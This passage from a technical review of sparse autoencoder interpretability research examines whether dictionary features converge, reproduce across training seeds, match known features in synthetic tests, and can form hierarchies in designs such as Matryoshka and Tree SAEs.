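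This is a serious problem for defining true features as whatever an unlimited dictionary would return. The limit exists, but it is close to a list of the training examples. In the terms of Leask and colleagues, such a dictionary would be nearly complete, and the data and λ would largely determine it, but hardly any of its latents would be atomic. More training text would add latents even if the model stayed the same.

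### How far real SAEs are from that limit

The result assumes an L1 or similar penalty and a finite dataset, since a continuous range of vectors can contain infinitely many rays. It also assumes ideal activations, as Dorrell's account of absorption does. Real encoders are limited, and those limits may have stopped the tiling when the radius varied.

Training must also find the optimum. Dorrell proves that training on N activation vectors cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents, but calls this setting unrealistic. For 8 billion vectors, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents. The solution with one latent per vector needs only N latents, but nothing guarantees that training will reach it if the dictionary has fewer than N(N + 1)/2.

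Even at ordinary widths, the theory implies that an ideal dictionary could still gain from another latent if it ever activates two different latents together. With the penalty written as 2λ times L1, as in Dorrell, adding a latent can lower the loss unless the error on every activation vector has length λ or less. At an optimum, the L1 penalty leaves an error of exactly λ along each active latent. The total error is therefore at least √2 λ when two perpendicular latents are active, and more than λ for any two different directions.

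The SAE that Dorrell tested on GPT-2 small behaves much as this predicts. The typical error along an active latent was 2.38, close to the SAE's λ of about 2.32. SAEs of this kind usually have dozens of latents active on each token, so a wider one should have a lower loss. This helps explain why features have kept splitting at every width so far, and it means continued splitting is not evidence that the model has more features to find.

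### When sparsity is a budget

Peng and colleagues argue that there is one true set of atomic features. In their theory, a dictionary can use up to K latents on each input without penalty. Once it contains all the atomic features, it reconstructs every input exactly, so adding more latents can't improve it. Under an L1 penalty, each active latent adds to the loss, so there is always a reason to replace two with one. TopK SAEs are closer to the setup Peng and colleagues use, because using fewer than k latents doesn't lower their loss, so Dorrell's argument for one latent per vector doesn't directly apply to them.

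One of the theory's conditions also implies that no two dictionary directions can have a cosine similarity above 1 − γ², where γ is a fixed constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the limit is 0.75. This excludes fine tiling and the very tight clusters of the 2023 conjecture. The uniqueness theorem also requires an infinite variety of feature strengths, so it does not apply to a finite dataset. The two theories describe different problems, so they can both be correct.

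Peng and colleagues give an example of why a dictionary should contain atomic features, but it works only for a small vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been simpler. But a large enough vocabulary has room for "tree", "sidewalk" and the combined word, and a speaker trying to use as few words as possible will say the combined one whenever it fits.

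Their true features are therefore those of the most economical dictionary, not the widest. This definition is better than one based on an unlimited dictionary because it doesn't reward listing the training data. It requires choosing K correctly, although their simulations suggest some leeway.

In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every wider SAE trained, up to 131,072 latents. But even the widest of these SAEs is far narrower than Dorrell's limit, so the result is better evidence for a stable core of features at practical widths than for convergence.

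### Feature counts that level off

In one experiment, the number of features stopped growing as the dictionary widened. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of features depends on dictionary size. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each depending on whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents at several L1 penalty strengths.

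With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every size the researchers tested. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. They conclude that an SAE can measure the network's own structure if the penalty is strong enough, but can divide features arbitrarily if it is weak.

The count in this experiment is not the number of latents. If pᵢ is now latent i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

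F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equally active latents give F = 10, but a latent that hardly ever fires adds almost nothing to F. Splitting a latent with share p of the activation into two equal halves multiplies F by 2^p. Splitting one of the ten equal latents raises F by about 7%, from 10 to 10.7, while splitting a latent with 0.1% of the activation raises it by only 0.07%. The plateau is therefore evidence that the busiest latents stopped splitting. Rare latents may still be splitting, and most of the new latents in a language model's SAE appear among them.

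The tasks are also far simpler than language, and the number of meaningful features has a known bound. The feature count for a language model might level off too, but at a width nobody has reached. A stronger penalty also suppresses weak features, so a plateau can mean either that the SAE has found every feature or that it is ignoring the rest. If a researcher chooses the penalty because it makes the count level off, the plateau is partly a result of that choice. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that absolute counts vary with the SAE's settings, and recommend using them only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

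## Do repeated runs and tests with known answers recover the same features?

If a network has one set of true features, independent attempts to find them should agree. Bricken and colleagues reported encouraging evidence of such agreement in 2023. They trained two one-layer models from different random starting points and trained an SAE on each. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations on the same text were most similar. The median correlation between paired latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons.

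A latent that arose by chance in one training run would be unlikely to appear in another, so Bricken and colleagues took the agreement between runs as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. The match is far from exact, though, because a correlation of 0.72 means that one latent's activations account for only about half the variance in the other's. The comparison with neurons may also favour the latents slightly, because a dictionary wider than the layer offers more candidates for the best match.

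A bias in the method could also produce agreement. Both models learned from the same kind of text, and both SAEs minimised the same loss. If that loss favours a single latent for red triangles, or a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short", such latents should tend to appear in both dictionaries. Agreement is therefore evidence against accidents of a single run, but not against errors common to all runs.

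Bricken and colleagues partly addressed this with a control experiment on a model with shuffled weights, whose latents were far less interpretable overall. So the method and the text alone don't account for most of the interpretable latents in the trained model.

### Changing only the random seed

A more direct test is to train SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose did this with two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

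To compare the two dictionaries, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the latents met both conditions. The unshared fraction fell slowly as they added runs, and with nine runs about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

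Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some were not. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description was good at predicting when the latent fired (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The latent paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run of the same width finds.

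Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction fell as they widened the dictionary, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Under the convergence claim, the fraction should rise. However, they trained SAEs of different widths on the same amount of text, and they also found that longer training increases the overlap. Wider dictionaries contain rarer latents, which have fewer training examples each, so some of the decline may come from insufficient training.

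The type of SAE matters too. Leask and colleagues had found matches for 94% of latents in GPT-2, but with narrower dictionaries and an L1 penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several designs at a single layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a latent with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did:

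| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Across 96 training runs of the TopK SAE with 64 active latents, a latent reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 42%, probably in part because the dictionary was half as wide and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

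The L1 SAEs were the most stable. This holds even between two SAEs that explain about the same variance (the second and third rows), although the L1 SAE needed almost three times as many active latents. Greater stability doesn't make their latents more accurate. An L1 penalty also encourages combined latents and absorption, and L1 SAEs with different seeds could reliably learn the same wrong features.

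Paulo and Belrose warn that agreement between two SAEs in Gemma Scope, the public collection behind several of the results described earlier, may partly reflect a common starting point. Gemma Scope's developers told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed.

### Latents that fail to reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction. Unstable latents fired on about 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. The researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for this difference, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often involved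 phrases and grammatical constructions.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

They suggest that many unstable latents come from a region of activation space that every SAE finds but divides up differently. Many sets of directions can span the same subspace and reconstruct its vectors about equally well, so two runs could find the same subspace without sharing any directions within it.

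In a test on artificial data in 32 dimensions, 80 of the 100 true features pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable directions occupied 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%. The main subspace from one run fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. But a random subspace of about the same size would capture around 60% of the squared length of any direction, so some of that fit is expected by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

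Researchers can make dictionaries more stable by combining runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE of the original width with the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. That training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction. Other methods they review include tying decoder directions to examples in the data and training the SAE on text generated by the language model itself. None of these methods removes a bias that all the runs share.

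The amount of training text affects reproducibility even when reconstruction hardly changes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with ones trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. With a BatchTopK SAE, only 2% of latents matched those from the full run after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction at 50 million was already close to the full run's.

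At 5 million tokens, 67% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder comparisons, but most of these partners were not very similar to their latents. In two of the paper's three example pairs, which come from a different SAE design, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance, so those two runs probably shared a starting point. The agreement between the encoder and decoder comparisons could therefore partly result from latents starting in the same place.

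### Random networks and random directions

Plausible descriptions are not enough to show that latents reflect what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic descriptions of latents can also be plausible when the SAE is trained on a transformer with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this on a randomly initialised GPT-2, where some latents had high scores.

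Their reproducibility test did separate the trained network from the random one. SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable set of latents over a wide range of similarity thresholds, while on the random network the stable share collapsed. So the training text and the SAE method are not enough to produce the stable latents. But this control can't detect absorption or combined latents, because both could depend on structure that only a trained model has.

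*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the model. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the rest of the SAE. Another lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting value to at least 0.8. If common benchmarks measured whether an SAE had found the model's features, these baselines should score much worse than ordinary SAEs.

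On Gemma-2-2B, the constrained baselines often scored about as well as ordinary SAEs. A single latent in the baseline with fixed random directions could detect properties such as sentiment with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained BatchTopK SAE. The baseline with the looser constraint had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The baselines were further behind on reconstruction, where the looser one explained 79% of the variance and the one with fixed directions 58%, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE.

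The looser baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that value, so it can contain a good deal of a learned feature. The result for fixed directions is therefore stronger evidence that a sparse autoencoder can score well on these benchmarks without finding true features.

The researchers tried the looser constraint because they had noticed that reconstruction nearly stops improving while most directions are still near their random starting values. If SAEs usually train this way, that would help explain why changing the seed changes the latents.

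### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers choose the true features, so they can check directly whether an SAE recovers them. In a four-feature toy model by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE recovered independent features perfectly. However, the model had 50 dimensions, so the test did not involve superposition.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 were present on each input, independently of one another. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active per input, matching the true values. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

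When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, yet these three designs still explained about 67% of the variance. The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, since TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were almost equally stable in GPT-2.

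The second test used more realistic feature frequencies, ranging from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other SAEs recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This resembles the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet, except that here every feature could have had its own latent.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, added hierarchy. The data combined 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight present at a time. Plascencia divided the features into parent-child pairs and varied the share of pairs, from none to all, in which the child could occur only with its parent.

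The SAEs had an L1 penalty and 128, 256 or 512 latents. Full recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment achieved this, and neither did any of the 3,300 more that Plascencia trained with a faster procedure to cover every combination of settings. A third of those had too few latents to succeed. At the best setting, with twice as many latents as features, the SAEs recovered an average of 4.6% of the features.

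The SAEs in the main experiment reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but activated far too many latents. In the data without hierarchy, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on a typical input, although only eight features were present. The median similarity between a feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings. These values are higher than the roughly 0.34 expected from 256 random directions, but well below the required 0.95. Doubling the training time at the most promising setting with 256 latents made almost no difference.

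Plascencia's SAEs did not show absorption either. None had a latent close to a combination of two features, even though absorption is the best possible solution in a two-feature version of the problem. Proofs about the best dictionary may therefore not describe what training finds, although Dorrell's condition did hold in a real GPT-2 SAE.

What we can conclude is limited because even the strongest penalty, equivalent to λ = 0.02 in the loss given at the start, is weak for features with strengths between 1 and 2. However, the latents matched the features best at a lower penalty, so a stronger one wouldn't necessarily help. The vectors probably contained enough information to recover the features, since TopK succeeded with more features per dimension in the previous experiment.

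The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, introduced earlier for its narrow dictionaries, has the most varied structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees of parents and children, in which siblings never occur together. The features are also randomly correlated. Besides F1, the benchmark measures the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, after pairing each latent with a different feature.

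Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents on both scores, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had better reconstruction but worse latents. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation vector. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but their latents got worse, so their reconstruction seems to have relied on accidental overlaps between features.

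Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs themselves are at fault, because every feature in their data is a direction. But their SAEs had only one latent for every four features, which makes hedging likely. The benchmark measures how cleanly a narrow dictionary picks out common features, not whether a wide enough one would recover every feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check evaluation methods. It adds an artificial SAE with the first 4,096 true features and exact activations, and some deliberately damaged SAEs. A good evaluation should rank the artificial SAE above ordinary SAEs and the damaged ones below them.

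### When should recovery succeed?

Theorists have identified conditions under which an SAE should find the true features, but language models may not meet them. The earlier result by Cui and colleagues applies when features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. An n-dimensional space can hold at most 2n such directions. Even the five features that Elhage and colleagues' tiny network arranged in a pentagon break the second condition, because neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.31. The tight clusters proposed in the 2023 conjecture would break it more severely.

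Hierarchies are also hard to reconcile with extreme sparsity, because a child feature always occurs with its parent, while independent features that are each very rare almost never occur together. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues allows features to occur together, but requires their combinations to be varied enough. Correlated features that sometimes occur apart may still meet this requirement. A strict hierarchy allows fewer combinations, since the child never occurs without its parent.

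Ghosh and colleagues prove a different kind of result, about whether two SAEs will agree. As the data grow, an SAE trained on all of them and one trained on a random fraction approach the same dictionary if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs have the same design and training objective.
- Both samples are large enough for the average loss to approach its true value.
- Training comes close to the best possible dictionary.
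- All the best dictionaries contain the same features.

The third condition is doubtful in practice. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima where training can stop. Feature manifolds can violate the fourth condition. For example, latents spaced evenly around a circle reconstruct it equally well after any rotation, so no single set of directions is best.

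Even if all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the SAEs agree with each other. If one feature is a strict parent of another, both SAEs could converge on the same absorbing latent and fail to recover the child feature.

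## Can one dictionary hold both broad and fine features?

The SAE loss rewards absorbing broad features, so more data or more training runs won't prevent it. Several groups have therefore changed the loss or the architecture so that a single dictionary keeps broad latents alongside fine ones. Whether such a dictionary describes the model depends on whether the model represents concepts in a hierarchy.

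### How models represent hierarchies

The best-known evidence comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had defined directions for concepts with a natural contrast, such as male and female. Park and colleagues extended this to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal". In their account, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. Moving from "bird" towards "fish" should therefore change which animal the model represents, but not the probability that it represents an animal. They tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, using WordNet, a database that records relations such as a bird being a kind of animal.

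The parent and child directions, p and c, have this geometry in the earlier calculations about absorption. If the geometry is right, an ideal dictionary would have one latent for "animal" and another for each refinement.

The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. A simple case suggests how this could happen. Suppose all of a model's word vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and a researcher estimates each concept's vector as the mean of its words' vectors. Let a be the mean for n animals and b the mean for some of them. Then a · b and a · a are both 1/n, so a is exactly perpendicular to b − a. This is true whether b averages the birds or animals picked at random. Right angles are therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy unless arbitrary groups of words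 fail the same test.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but explain it more simply. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near one another in text. From this, they prove that the main axes of variation among the word vectors should separate broad branches first and then finer ones. In a small tree of organisms, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They found this broad-to-fine order in word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B. A model could therefore have hierarchical geometry without any special mechanism for categories.

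The result also helps explain why narrow dictionaries tend to be coarse. Nava and Wyart fitted a formula to the organism tree, and it gives the axis separating plants from animals about 1.5 times as much variance as the axis separating birds from fish. A method limited to a few directions will therefore reduce its squared error most by representing the broad distinction first.

The Gemma vectors in both studies come from the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. SAEs usually work on earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to those layers and to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, an example of a baseball player.

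### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first latents in the order, and each larger one adds more. The version that *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tests on Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents and five nested dictionaries, called prefixes, which end at latents 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Its loss adds up the errors of all five:

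loss = Σ_m ‖x − (b_dec + f₁(x) d₁ + … + f_m(x) d_m)‖² + α L_aux

The sum runs over the five values of m, and L_aux is a small term that discourages dead latents. The loss has no sparsity penalty because BatchTopK limits how many latents are active.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose an input p + c contains a parent feature p and a child feature c, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose also that the parent latent is in the first prefix and the child latent is in a later group.

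| On the input p + c | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a prefix with only the parent latent | 1 | 2 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on the last two rows, so absorption gives the lower loss. In a Matryoshka SAE, an inactive parent latent also adds 1 to the error of every prefix that lacks the child latent, which is four of the five prefixes if the child is in the last group. Absorption would still let another latent be active in the parent's place, but a fine latent from the last group could lower only one of the five errors.

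With an L1 penalty, a small amount of absorption should remain. If the child latent supplies a share δ of the parent's direction, the error of one prefix rises by δ² while the penalty falls by λδ, so the total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2, or 0.05 when λ is 0.1. In an ordinary SAE, the loss keeps falling until δ reaches 1.

The protection against absorption works only between groups. If the parent and child latents are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, and the incentive for absorption returns. The last group in the Gemma dictionary holds 34,816 latents, more than half the total. Drawing the prefix lengths at random avoids fixed boundaries, but on Gemma random lengths did slightly worse than fixed ones on some tests. The early prefixes are also narrow dictionaries, so their latents are prone to hedging.

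### What nesting gains and costs

The paper first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. Parent latents in an ordinary SAE stopped firing when their children fired, but those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing, and its latents' directions closely matched the true features. However, the Matryoshka SAE's training was given the true average number of active features and adjusted the sparsity penalty to reach it.

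The paper also shows the difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and kept the broad one intact.

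The largest experiment compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 40 latents active on average, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

A single Matryoshka latent did better than a single BatchTopK latent at every sparsity level on 35 detection tasks, on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages. The advantage was larger in tests that removed latents. In one, researchers trained a classifier on biased data in which, for example, nurses were always women, then removed the latents that carried gender. The classifier recovered more of its accuracy on professions with Matryoshka latents than with any other design. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on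 almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

The main drawbacks are the slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time. The lost variance may not affect the model much. When Gemma ran on the reconstructions, its predictions were about as good with either design, at least when many latents were active. In a shorter experiment, giving the small prefixes less weight in the loss improved Gemma's predictions but increased absorption.

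One test, reported in an appendix, used models trained only on board games, where researchers know many of the features in advance, such as which piece stands on which square. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs at recovering these features, and slightly worse when many latents were active. Board positions may have little hierarchy for nesting to preserve, but less absorption of first letters still does not guarantee better features in general.

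Nesting also lets a researcher cut a single dictionary to different sizes. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Matryoshka SAEs with a method that takes less compute, which ranks the latents of an ordinary SAE by their mean squared activation and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed Gemma's activation vectors better at every size, but the cut-down ordinary SAEs had more interpretable latents. Cutting an ordinary SAE doesn't make the remaining latents any broader, so the smaller dictionary is an incomplete list of features rather than a coarse summary. The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the whole input by itself, so it is closer to the summary that Bricken and colleagues had in mind.

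### Assigning each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which fine latents belong to which broad ones. Researchers usually infer this afterwards by looking for pairs in which the parent fires whenever the child does. Cao and colleagues show that this rule, which they call activation coverage, also pairs unrelated latents. One latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but the rule made it a parent of many others. Another, for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", had a supposed child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fired on those words, though very weakly.

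They therefore add a reconstruction condition. For each candidate child, they train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which it fires, and treat the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the child concept. The score of a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where both decoder directions have length 1. The score is high only if both latents help to build the concept. If the concept is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, one from each latent, both products are 0.71. For the political latent, the product with the time latent was much lower than for two latents that really do specialise in expressions of time, so the pair scored poorly.

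Their Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It arranges the latents in layers and gives each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A latent can fire only if its parent fires, which guarantees activation coverage. Like the Matryoshka loss, the training loss adds up several reconstruction errors, one for each layer combined with all earlier layers. A parent must therefore help reconstruct the input even without its children, which pushes its direction towards what the children have in common.

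A child latent whose parent rarely fires would get almost no training, so every few thousand steps the method moves dead latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors. The paper still lists dead latents as the design's main weakness.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activation vectors better. They also had many more parent–child pairs in which both directions were among the five closest to the probe's direction. That comparison favours the Tree SAE, since its loss was designed to produce such pairs. Still, the parents and children in the trees seem to have avoided absorption. In one Tree SAE, their decoder directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.044, whereas a child latent that had fully absorbed its parent, as in the example above, would have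 a similarity of 0.71.

Some latents, such as the one for " P" in mathematical text, have more than one natural parent, but a Tree SAE can give each of them only one.

H-SAE, a design by Muchane and colleagues, fixes even more of the structure in advance. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained a version with 361 broad latents, each with its own set of 16 finer ones. When a broad latent is active, only one latent from its set can be active with it.

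### What counts as a good hierarchy?

Each of these designs came with its own tests, which makes them hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven criteria that apply to all of them:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent corresponds to a concept people can understand |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Children are more specific than their parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble one another |
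| Activation implication | The parent is active whenever a child is |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as active as the child |
| Frequent refinement | When the parent is active, some child often is too |
| Conditional correlation | The parent's activation rises with its children's |

They trained six kinds of SAE, with about 6,100 latents each, on vectors from three vision models. For every design except H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy, they linked a child latent to a parent latent if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity.

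The ordinary TopK SAE did surprisingly well, even though its training did not encourage a hierarchy. About a third of its latents belonged to one, and the parents were mostly broader than their children. However, parents often activated more weakly than their children, and their activations did not rise and fall together.

The Matryoshka SAE with nested prefixes had more consistent activations, but its latents were mostly abstract, and children were no more specific than their parents. This contrasts with the results on Gemma-2-2B, although the dictionaries here were much smaller and described images. A different kind of Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct each input from the 64 strongest latents, then the 128 strongest, and so on, did best overall. With vectors from the image model CLIP, 1,147 of its latents were at the third level of the hierarchy or deeper, compared with 80 for the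 TopK SAE and two for the version with nested prefixes. Some of that depth may be repetition, though, because about 1,700 of its latents overlapped so heavily with a sibling that Grandien and colleagues consider them potentially redundant.

H-SAE's design ensured that it met the requirement for frequent refinement, but its hierarchy made little sense. For example, one parent latent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

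Absorption remained a problem for all the designs. The 90% rule excludes pairs in which the parent often fails to activate, so the usual, hard form of absorption appears in these results mainly as missing links. Among the remaining pairs, Grandien and colleagues found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Every design had many groups with this pattern.

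The earlier account of partial absorption predicts that the parent latent's activation falls as the child latent's rises. If the child latent's direction is c + 0.3p, then at strength 1 it supplies 0.3 of the parent's direction and the parent latent supplies the other 0.7. At strength 2 the child latent supplies 0.6, so the parent latent needs to supply only 0.4. A test that checks only whether the parent latent is active would miss this, but anyone using its activation to measure how strongly the concept is present would get the wrong answer.

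Activation dominance is harder to justify as a requirement. Grandien and colleagues themselves describe an image in which an egg is easy to recognise but the kind of bird that laid it is not. The size of an activation also reflects the length of the corresponding vector component, and Park and colleagues' geometry does not require the component for "animal" to be longer than the refinement for "bird".

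### Found in the model or imposed by the loss?

H-SAE shows that a dictionary's hierarchy can be perfectly regular but mean little, since its 361 groups of 16 would exist whatever the data contained. The Tree SAE's gate likewise guarantees that parents cover their children, so perfect coverage in a trained Tree SAE is not evidence about the model.

The nested loss is less rigid. Suppose the first prefix has room for only one latent to cover several equally common features that never occur together. If the features' directions are perpendicular, the earlier calculation for merged latents shows that a broad latent has no advantage over a latent for just one feature. If the directions nearly coincide, the first prefix should learn a broad latent, and the hierarchy then reflects a component that the features share in the model's activation vectors.

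Features that often occur together are more troublesome. A narrow prefix can merge them even if their directions are unrelated, and later latents can then separate them. The merged latent looks like a parent of the later ones, even though the features share only the contexts in which they appear. Grandien and colleagues found such a group in the best of their SAEs. Its parent responded mainly to birds flying against open sky, and its children covered the moon, plants and birds.

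The hierarchy also depends on the model and its training data. In the same SAE, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP places these scenes close together because it learned from captioned images and the scenes share a word. The hierarchy reflects how CLIP represents the scenes, even though people wouldn't normally group them this way. How sensible a hierarchy looks is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it reflects the model or is an artefact of the SAE's loss.

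The best evidence that some of these hierarchies are in the model comes from tests that don't depend on the dictionary, such as the linear probe for first letters in Gemma. When a Matryoshka SAE keeps its "starts with S" latent active on "short", that matches what researchers had already found with the probe. But first letters are unusually easy to check because the right answer is known for every word. Nobody has made the equivalent check for most broad latents.

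Park and colleagues' account suggests two tests of whether a parent latent in the dictionary is also a parent in the model. If "animal" is a parent in the model, changing the animal direction should affect the model's outputs about birds, fish and dogs alike. Replacing the "bird" refinement with the "fish" refinement should leave the probability of "animal" unchanged. A parent latent that only records shared contexts should fail the first test, and a child latent that has absorbed part of its parent may fail the second.

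### Grouping latents by hand

Most analysts work with dictionaries that have no built-in hierarchy, so they regroup split features themselves. In their 2025 work on circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another as a model processes a prompt, Anthropic researchers grouped related features by hand into "supernodes". This is manageable one prompt at a time, because each prompt activates only a small part of the dictionary. An analyst can also group the same feature differently in different prompts, which a fixed tree does not allow.

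The Matryoshka SAE work includes an interactive viewer that can suggest the groups. It traces latents through ordinary SAEs of increasing width, using a one-directional version of the masked cosine similarity from Bricken and colleagues. Some latents have several parents, and the viewer shows only the closest, which makes the display easier to read but hides some of the links.

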